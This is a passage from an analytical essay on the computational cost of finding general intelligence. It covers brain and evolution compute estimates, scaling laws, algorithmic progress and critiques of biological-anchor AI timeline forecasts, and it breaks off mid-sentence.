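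A test chosen in advance would help answer this question. Tsvi said that it would be strong evidence if a system formed interesting concepts for itself, even ones people already had. One proposed test is whether a system trained on almost no human mathematics can come up with Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that no list can contain every infinite string of bits.

### Culture as a way out of local optima

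People get most of their advanced concepts from other people. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, proposed that this is how they escape local optima that would trap someone learning alone. The connections in a brain change only gradually, so Bengio supposes that each person learns by local search. Abstract concepts depend on many layers of processing, which makes them especially hard to find by local search. Many are also too recent to have evolved genetically.

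Other people can supply hints through language. Suppose a parent and a child see the same dog, and the parent says "dog". If the child's brain tries to predict what the parent will say, the word acts as a label for a concept several layers above the raw image. The parent doesn't need to know about the child's neurons. Later conversations can provide labels for concepts built from earlier ones.

A discovery then has to happen only once. If one person in a million finds an idea in a lifetime, a population of ten million that never communicates will contain about ten people who have it, and the idea is lost when they die. If they can teach it, everyone can learn it. For ten such ideas, the chance that a given person finds all ten independently is about 1 in 10⁶⁰, but a society that teaches can collect them one at a time. Bengio also expected language to speed up the search by letting people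 combine parts of different ideas. This works only if each part is useful enough by itself for people to pass it on.

Bengio's evidence came from artificial networks, which he and his colleagues had compared by their answers to 10,000 test examples. No two training runs ended with the same function. Networks whose layers were first trained one at a time reached better solutions, in a region that networks starting from random weights never entered.

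Engineers have since learned to train much deeper networks from random weights, so the methods of the time caused part of the difficulty. The idea that hints help has held up better, because labelling the intermediate steps helped in the parity experiments. It is still a hypothesis that human brains get stuck in the same way.

Bengio's proposal makes copying seem less like a defect of language models. Almost nobody reinvents the integral, and people who learn it from a teacher can still use it to make discoveries. Tsvi could reply that these people had already formed thousands of everyday concepts without a teacher. A commenter on the dialogue said we might have to raise a billion people to get one who noticeably advances a given field. Tsvi answered that all children have the relevant ability, and that most use it on things other people already know.

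### One general method or many special ones

How much a new concept helps in other fields depends on whether general intelligence is one method or many. The exploratory essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* calls intelligence compact if a single method works efficiently across all the fields that matter in the real world, and composite if it consists of many narrow methods and some way of choosing, creating and combining them. AIXI counts as composite even though its definition is short, because it relies on an enormous collection of other programs.

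If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting prices, and it should need little extra training to learn a new field. If intelligence is composite, the system has to learn most fields separately.

The essay leans towards the composite view of the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other tasks, such as reading braille. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, mentions a similar case in AI, in which the language model GPT-2 could identify images reasonably well with few modifications.

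These findings conflict less if we separate the method of learning from what is learned. Gradient descent is a short rule that can train networks for chess, speech and protein folding, but a network trained only on chess cannot predict how proteins fold. Babies become more specialised in recognising human faces as they grow, and this could likewise come from one general method applied to the faces they see most.

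Learned skills seem to transfer only partly. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games but fell short on Epoch AI's everyday work. Yet language models can write code, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games, so these fields probably share many useful parts.

A direct experiment would be to give one of two copies of a model extra training in one field, then measure how much data each copy needs to learn an unrelated field. If the method is compact, the extra training should greatly reduce the data needed for most pairs of fields, whereas with a composite method it should reduce the data only where the two fields share concepts.

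### The falling apple

Even a system that was perfect at forming concepts would need evidence to decide which ones apply to the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once claimed that a superintelligence would need very little. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* quotes a passage in which he describes one watching a falling apple through a webcam and inventing general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame. Yudkowsky allowed that Newton's theory might still be the leading hypothesis then.

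Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts from rest. The apple falls about 0.5 cm between the first and second frames and 1.6 cm between the second and third, which suggests that it is speeding up. But Newton's theory and general relativity give predictions for this fall that differ by about one part in a billion. Over 2.2 cm, that is a difference smaller than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. If general relativity takes 500 more bits to write down, a learner that weights hypotheses by simplicity will assign it a probability 2⁵⁰⁰ times lower than that of Newton's theory, both before and after seeing the apple.

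The post reports an earlier critic's objection that countless possible universes would produce the same three images. It also gives a simpler example, in which we know only that the first of someone's three siblings is male and the second is female. No amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third.

An ideal reasoner that considers every program has general relativity on its list before it sees the first frame. The frames would have to raise the theory's probability, and they contain almost no evidence that could do so. Yudkowsky's defenders would therefore gain little by saying that the claim was about thinking of general relativity and that the critics are talking about confirming it.

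The post also argues that a learner starting from nothing could not reach general relativity quickly, even if the images contained enough information. Every inference takes steps, and a system that skips some must have got the necessary knowledge from somewhere. The argument is plausible, but the post concedes that nobody knows how many steps the discovery needs.

Thinking can still produce knowledge without new observations. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo reviews ways to do this, such as explaining something to oneself or drawing an analogy, and concludes that AI can also learn this way. In mathematics there may be nothing to observe. We learn something new about the chessboard from the colouring argument, even though the answer followed from the rules of the puzzle.

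A learner can also choose what to observe. With 1,000 rival hypotheses, ten yes-or-no experiments can identify the right one if each rules out half of those that remain. Testing the hypotheses one at a time could take 999 experiments. Faster search can find the better experiments, but somebody still has to carry them out. It would not shorten a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

### Efficiency in learning skills

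François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, built the need for data into a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights and averages, a learner's score on a task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the learner has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the learner started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning.

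Suppose two learners reach the same standard at equally difficult new games, and both start with 1,000 bits of relevant knowledge. If the first needs another 1,000 bits of experience and the second needs 9,000, their totals are 2,000 and 10,000 bits, so the first is five times as intelligent by this measure. Running the second on a computer a million times faster would not change its score.

Chollet therefore treats skill gained from huge amounts of training as weak evidence of intelligence. The *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, compares maintaining language models to whack-a-mole, because workers patch failing prompts one at a time and small changes make the patched prompts fail again. In the dialogue with Tsvi, Abram answered a similar complaint by pointing out that AI developers can keep trying for as long as they like. Both could be right, since many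 patches might produce a very capable system that still learns inefficiently.

A learner that tested every program in order of length could get an excellent score under the formula if it ever finished, because it would start with few priors and need little experience. The formula does not count computation, although Chollet noted that one could also measure efficiency in computing, time or energy. The ARC Prize contest addresses this by limiting guesses to two per puzzle and capping computing power and time, on the grounds that brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence.

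## How much hardware learning has needed so far

The fifth premise is that the hardware for general intelligence is or will be affordable. Chollet's formula doesn't address this because it ignores computation. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts. That proves human-level learning can run on modest hardware, but not that anyone can afford the search for such a design.

### The brain's operations per second

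Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would match the brain's performance:

- Count the signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
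- Scale up from a part. Computers can do some of the work of the retina and the visual cortex, so one can multiply their cost by the size of the rest of the brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight, because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may not resemble the rest.
- Use the energy budget. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts pays for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more FLOP than that.
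- Use the rate at which parts of the brain send each other information. Carlsmith mentions this method only briefly.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. In 2020 a processor that did 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so ten of them could do 10¹⁵ for about $100,000. They would also have needed enough memory, fast enough connections and the right software. Carlsmith says the software may be very hard to create.

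### A lifetime of learning

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood. Using the range of speeds estimated by counting signals, the total is 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Ajeya Cotra used this total in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. She multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than biological ones, and partly because many neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She gave the resulting estimate a weight of only 5 per cent. One reason was that 10²⁴ FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019, and none of the many companies that could have spent that much or more had produced a world-changing AI. She also thought that a model trained with so little compute would probably be too small, and its training tasks too short, to work.

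Steven Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. If a chip does five billion FLOP per joule, running 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's power. So the conversion from neurons to FLOP already makes the machine much less efficient than the brain.

Byrnes expects a factor well below 1, because a computer would run the brain's learning method directly instead of imitating its neurons. A laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, one line of code that calculates a sine may do the same job as 30 neurons that send a wave of activity around a loop.

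But Byrnes assumes that the brain uses a learning method quite unlike today's networks, and that somebody will discover it, so his argument is no reason to expect today's methods to need so little computing power. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Somebody who hears 20,000 words a day for 30 years hears about 220 million words, roughly 70,000 times fewer.

### The cost of re-running evolution

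A newborn brain is already the result of a long evolutionary search. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat that search.

One estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution starts with insects, which contain most of the neurons on land. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Allowing for all other animals raises this tenfold, to 10²⁵. A very simple simulation takes about 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, so simulating them all in real time takes 10²⁸ FLOP per second. Fitting the billion years into one year of running time raises this to 10³⁷ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP over the year.

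Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is, although the inputs they list seem to put the low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Computers were then becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, so a century of growth at that rate would multiply their power by about 10¹⁵ and only just reach the bottom of the range.

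Engineers could avoid much of this computation because evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Much of the selection was for things like immune systems, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and evolution could get stuck in local optima that a person would notice. It also made no use of statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations, and the fourth premise depends on the savings from using them. Shulman and Bostrom say that removing such inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

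Evolution must have found most of a human learner's starting knowledge through a long series of small gains, much as gradient descent does, because blind guessing could not have found that much. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If each had tested one random genome, they could have searched through strings of only 100 to 133 bits. Raj estimated the starting knowledge at 400 million bits.

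### Whether evolution was lucky

One can object that we would see a successful search even if success was extremely unlikely. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In a large enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve lives on one of those planets. This is an observation selection effect. If intelligence is that hard to evolve, the total computation for the search includes all the planets where it failed.

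Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent of people are, so if you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely once you have seen it.

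The self-indication assumption favours, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, our own existence is no evidence either way if we compare ourselves only with other intelligent observers.

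Other animals are still informative under that assumption, because we would be here whether or not octopuses were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. Evolving from a worm to a clever animal therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

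This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited nervous systems that, according to Shulman and Bostrom, evolved only once, and because none of them reached human level. Humans may also be preventing another species from evolving human-level intelligence, since they already occupy the niche it would fill. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the record rules out many particular ways it could be hard.

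### The argument that design is intractable

A forum user called Squark took the opposite view in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post from the mid-2010s. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some measure scores every program by its intelligence, so designing an AGI means searching for a program with a high score.
2. This search probably takes exponential time in the length of the program.
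3. Any program with human-level intelligence is probably long.
4. Evolution also had limited computing power, so its success must have been a fluke that we see only because we are here to see it.
5. Engineers can't rely on such a fluke, so they will have to copy the human brain.

Squark argued for step 2 mainly by analogy, comparing a general intelligence to a "magic wand" that solves any problem. Theorems in logic and complexity theory tend to rule out such things. Time-limited Solomonoff induction also takes exponential time.

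Squark explains the fluke by dividing human intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, which cannot arise that way. In this account, our chimp-like ancestors had a crude substitute that did the hard module's job in a narrow range of cases. Then the real hard module appeared by luck, and selection quickly adapted the easy module to it. This would explain why human intelligence developed so fast at the end.

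Commenters raised several objections:

- A growth rate says little about a fixed target. Even if the search takes exponential time, human level could lie within reach. Squark accepted this, and said that a definite answer would need much more work.
- Nobody needs the best program or the shortest. Good approximations to many NP-hard problems are quick to find. Squark agreed that this was possible, but still thought a proof of hardness would make success less likely.
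- Clever birds, dolphins and octopuses leave little room for a single lucky step.
- Computers had mastered the wrong skills. They already beat people at chess and planned deliveries for large companies, which no chimp can do, but they could not recognise objects in a jungle or control limbs as well as a chimp. This suggested that the step from worm to chimp was the harder one.
- A brain grows reliably from a few tens of thousands of genes. Whatever luck produced this process, it is now repeatable, and people can study it.

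Squark later called the post's treatment of observation selection "unforgivably oversimplified", but still thought there was a hard step somewhere. In the comments, Squark described human creativity as a collection of rules of thumb that nobody could practically invent without copying them from the brain. Squark's examples of what narrow AI could not do were proving theorems and forming physical theories.

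Trained networks have since undermined step 2. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take about 6.5 trillion bits to write down at 16 bits each. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 2⁸⁵. Even if each test took one operation, an exhaustive search with that much computation could cover only strings of about 85 bits. Most of the 6.5 trillion bits probably don't matter, but if only one in a billion did, 6,500 bits would still matter. The computation needed to find useful programs of this kind clearly does not grow exponentially with their length.

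The theorem-proving example has failed too, since AI has now disproved the unit distance conjecture. Squark could fairly reply that language models copy the brain indirectly, by learning from what people write, but this doesn't apply to every network. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about five million games against itself, with no human games to imitate. Go has a perfect verifier, so some human abilities may still be impossible to learn this way, but nobody has identified one that would make the whole search exponential.

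### Why small gains cost so much

If training isn't exponential, we can ask how its cost does grow. Researchers measure this with scaling laws, which are curves that relate a network's error to the resources its training used. The usual form is

L = E + a × C^(−α),

where L is the error in predicting the next token, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants found by experiment. E is a floor, the part of the error that no predictor could remove because text is partly random. The rest is the reducible error.

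The compute needed to bring the reducible error down to ε follows a power law, growing in proportion to (1/ε)^(1/α). In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found α to be about 0.05 for language models, treating the whole error as reducible. With that value, compute grows as (1/ε)²⁰, so halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

The computation needed grows as the 20th power of 1/ε, which is polynomial but very steep. For comparison, n²⁰ stays above 2ⁿ until n reaches about 144. Each halving of ε multiplies the computation by about a million, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of halvings.

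More recent measurements give similar values. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Mustafa Shukor and colleagues fitted a simple power law to models trained on text and images together and got an exponent of about 0.049.

However, the result depends on the floor. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69 in 2022, and their curve implies that the error above it falls with an exponent of about 0.154 as compute grows. The table shows how much compute must increase under each exponent.

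| Cut in reducible error | Exponent 0.05, no floor | Exponent 0.154, with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 315 times | 6.5 times |
| 50% | 1 million times | 90 times |

The last column, which looks much more hopeful, covers only part of the error. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test their results, the curve gives a total error of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Halving the reducible part takes 90 times the compute and lowers the total by only about 6 per cent. Under the law without a floor, the same reduction in the total would take about four times the compute.

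Nobody knows exactly how a fall in error translates into ability, but companies have begun to publish figures for both. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, another name for this prediction error. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With an exponent of 0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much compute. Important abilities can therefore appear after error falls by only 16 per cent.

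In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of the same record for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If the exponent were 0.05, a year of progress at the faster rate, starting from an error of 0.90, would take about 45 times as much effective compute. No company's hardware grows that fast, so better algorithms or better data probably account for much of the acceleration. However, OpenAI measured the error on its own computer code, and a shift towards training on code could make progress look faster than it was.

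Prediction error also doesn't measure everything that training achieves. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that prediction error is useful for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

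### The largest training runs

Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token of data. For Llama 3.1, 6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP mentioned above. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so most figures for the largest models are estimates by outsiders.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that rise from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

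The table shows the longest strings that an exhaustive search could cover with each of these amounts of compute, counting each test as one operation.

| Computation | FLOP | Exhaustive search it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 bits |
| Human learning to age 30, central estimate | 10²⁴ | 80 bits |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 84 bits |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 89 bits |
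| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | 90 bits |
| Evolution of nervous systems, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 148 bits |

GPT-6 Astra used about 50 million times as much compute as GPT-1. The same increase would let an exhaustive search cover hypotheses only 26 bits longer. GPT-6 Astra's total was about 1,000 times the central estimate for a human lifetime, and it happens to match Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷. It was less than a hundred-quadrillionth of the compute used by evolution.

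Some of the strongest models needed less. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, that amount is at the upper end of estimates for the computation in a human lifetime.

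Epoch AI (2026) estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, and their cost by a factor of 3.5, so the price of each FLOP has fallen by about 30 per cent a year. The largest training runs have recently grown more slowly, from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to nearly 10²⁷ three and a half years later, or by a factor of about three each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* similarly finds that the most expensive known run cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of dollars.

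Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to running chips for longer. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects that growth may slow after 2027 unless companies add chips faster to compensate.

The fifth premise also has to cover failed attempts. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, and expects a site in Wisconsin to reach more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. At 20 a month, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the whole site for about two and a half months. A company with one such site could make only a few attempts of that size a year, but many at the size of GPT-4. This favours designs that engineers can test on small models first, as they did for GPT-3, which Byrnes believes had only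 one full training run.

### Compute spent on each answer

A trained model also needs compute to answer, about two FLOP per token for each weight in use. Nesov guesses that one recent group of Claude models uses about 450 billion weights per token, which would take 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At 50 tokens a second, that would be 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

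Reasoning models have made answers much longer since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. A 2025 analysis found that their responses to benchmark questions were growing about fivefold in length each year, compared with about twofold for other models. By Nesov's figure, an agent that writes a million tokens on one task uses 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so about 110 million such tasks would use as much compute as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

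Compute for training and compute for answering can partly replace each other. In 2021, Andy Jones found that programs that play the board game Hex could reach the same standard with about a fifteenth of the search during play if they had ten times as much training. For language models, Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra computation at answer time could let a small model beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more training helped more.

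Whether extra training or longer search takes less computation also depends on how often people will use the model. If an extra 10²⁶ FLOP of training saves 10¹⁷ FLOP per task, it lowers total computation only after a billion tasks. For a single open problem in mathematics, it makes more sense to let an existing model search for longer.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

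Multiplying the two assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier estimates implied that algorithms had improved by a total factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The team removed the period's main inventions from small models one at a time and found that they accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other inventions described in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

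Most of the missing gain came from changes that help more as models grow. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which changed the exponent of the scaling law. Suppose an old method's error falls as C^(−0.04) and a new one's as C^(−0.05), where C is compute in some convenient unit. The old method needs about 32 million units to match the new one at a million, a gain of 32 times. At a trillion units, the gain is 1,000 times. Gundlach's team extrapolated such differences and could account for a gain of about 6,930 times at the largest scale.

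Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from having more hardware. Someone limited to small computers would have gained less than a factor of 100 from the same decade of research. This dependence on hardware also makes good ideas harder to find, because a change that would cut the computation in a full-size run by a factor of 1,000 may look unimpressive in a small test.

Learning methods have kept improving since the transformer. Nesov guesses that the improvements that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for training to about a third, which would let a company train a model like the first version of Fable with 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the brain shows that a learner with the right starting point can need 100 times less compute still. It is unknown how much of that factor is due to the brain's learning method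 and how much to what evolution had already built into it.

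## What the cost of search implies for forecasts

To turn an estimate of compute into a date, a forecaster has to know how fast the supply of compute is growing and whether anyone will know how to use it. The oldest such forecasts focused on hardware and assumed the software would follow.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, credit versions of the argument to Moravec, Solomonoff and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge:

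1. Within a few decades, hardware growth will make more processing power than a human brain's cheap.
2. Once that power is cheap, somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060.

The first premise has held up well. By Carlsmith's central estimate, processors as fast as a brain cost only about $100,000 in 2020. The second premise is much weaker, because people can have fast hardware without knowing what to run on it.

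The philosopher Anders Sandberg reviewed the evidence in his 2010 post *Why early singularities are softer*. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people working in computer science had grown 20-fold, yet machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

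### When software is the bottleneck

Shulman and Sandberg suggested that AI needs a series of rare discoveries, each of which can be made only after the one before. Ten thousand people working on such a series for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because an experiment has to finish before anyone can build on its result. If so, progress would be slow and irregular, and hardware trends would be little help in predicting its timing.

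A delay in software also affects what happens after human-level AI arrives. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and the software arrives 20 years after hardware with the computing power of a brain becomes affordable. The money that would once have run one human-level AI could then run about 1,000 copies, or one much faster copy. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would be gradual, because the first project could barely afford to run its own AI, and that a late arrival would be sudden. He found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival both late and gradual.

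Trained networks undermine the first half of this conclusion, because training a network takes far more compute than running it. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Nesov guesses that a recent Claude model needs about 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second to write 50 tokens a second. At the same efficiency, the processors used for the training run could run about 250,000 copies of the model, so an early arrival could be sudden too.

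### How biological anchors became dates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report replaced the vague second premise with a calculation. The report was about transformative AI, which Scott Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander says this would probably require AI about as smart as people.

The starting point, according to *Forecasting transformative AI*, is that training is expensive. The method estimates how expensive it would be for transformative AI, and when somebody could pay for it:

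1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a network of that speed with the algorithms of 2020.
3. Make other estimates of the requirement, such as the computation in a human childhood or in the whole of evolution. Give each a weight and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. Project the effective compute a developer could afford each year, which is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms.
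5. For each year, find the probability that the requirement is no larger than the affordable amount. The median forecast is the year when this reaches 50 per cent.

The second step depends heavily on how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Suppose it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs 10¹³ trials. Training takes 10²⁸ FLOP if each trial lasts one second, and 6 × 10³³ FLOP if each lasts a week. Cotra considered trials lasting from seconds to years.

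The table illustrates the last two steps with made-up requirements. It starts at about 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and shows when a steadily growing supply of computing power would reach each requirement.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Supply grows 3.6 times a year | Supply grows 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2042 | 2032 |
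| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2052 | 2037 |

If the three requirements are equally likely, the median date is 2042 at the slower rate, which is roughly what Cotra expected, and 2032 at the faster rate, which is roughly what happened.

### What the report got wrong

Cotra's median forecast was in the 2050s. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. She also left out the growing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference.

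Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year. She chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Alexander thinks she adjusted in the wrong direction, because matching an old network is an easy task on which researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

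In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's version using measured values, and it gave 2030. Alexander takes this as support for the method, since many people now expect a date around 2030. But matching other forecasts is weaker evidence than matching an actual event, and nobody has yet been able to check the compute requirement itself.

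Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, which *Moore's Law* dates to December 2021. According to *Bio Anchors*, his two main arguments were that the brain's computation is no use for estimating what a different design would need, and that unpredictable paradigm changes are more realistic than smooth algorithmic progress. To test the second against the past, he reasoned that if algorithms had become 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, the old methods with 50 times the compute should match any result from 2021, which he thought absurd. The experiments by Gundlach's team support him here, because they showed that the advantage of transformers grows with scale, so no single multiplier can describe it.

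Alexander replies that there has been no paradigm change as large as Yudkowsky seemed to predict. He credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first. Cotra's forecast was too late for a different reason, because existing methods turned out to be faster than she thought.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that Yudkowsky deserves more credit because reasoning models were the kind of change he meant. By one estimate, GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from longer answers, which Cotra's model left out. A commenter objected that computation at answer time soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace much growth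 in training.

The same post criticises the anchors because more than 90 per cent of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematodes, tiny worms that can have had little to do with human evolution. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result. The post replies that if a method can produce such an anchor, we have little reason to trust the others.

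David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific criticism, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that current technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure how good learning algorithms were in 2020. I think this is the most damaging objection, because the whole calculation starts from the computing power needed with 2020 algorithms.

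Cotra's model also gave less than a 10 per cent chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model about two years after it came out, said one cause was that it treated algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices as single fixed numbers, when both were very uncertain.

### How search cost changes the date

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a requirement F times larger delays the date by

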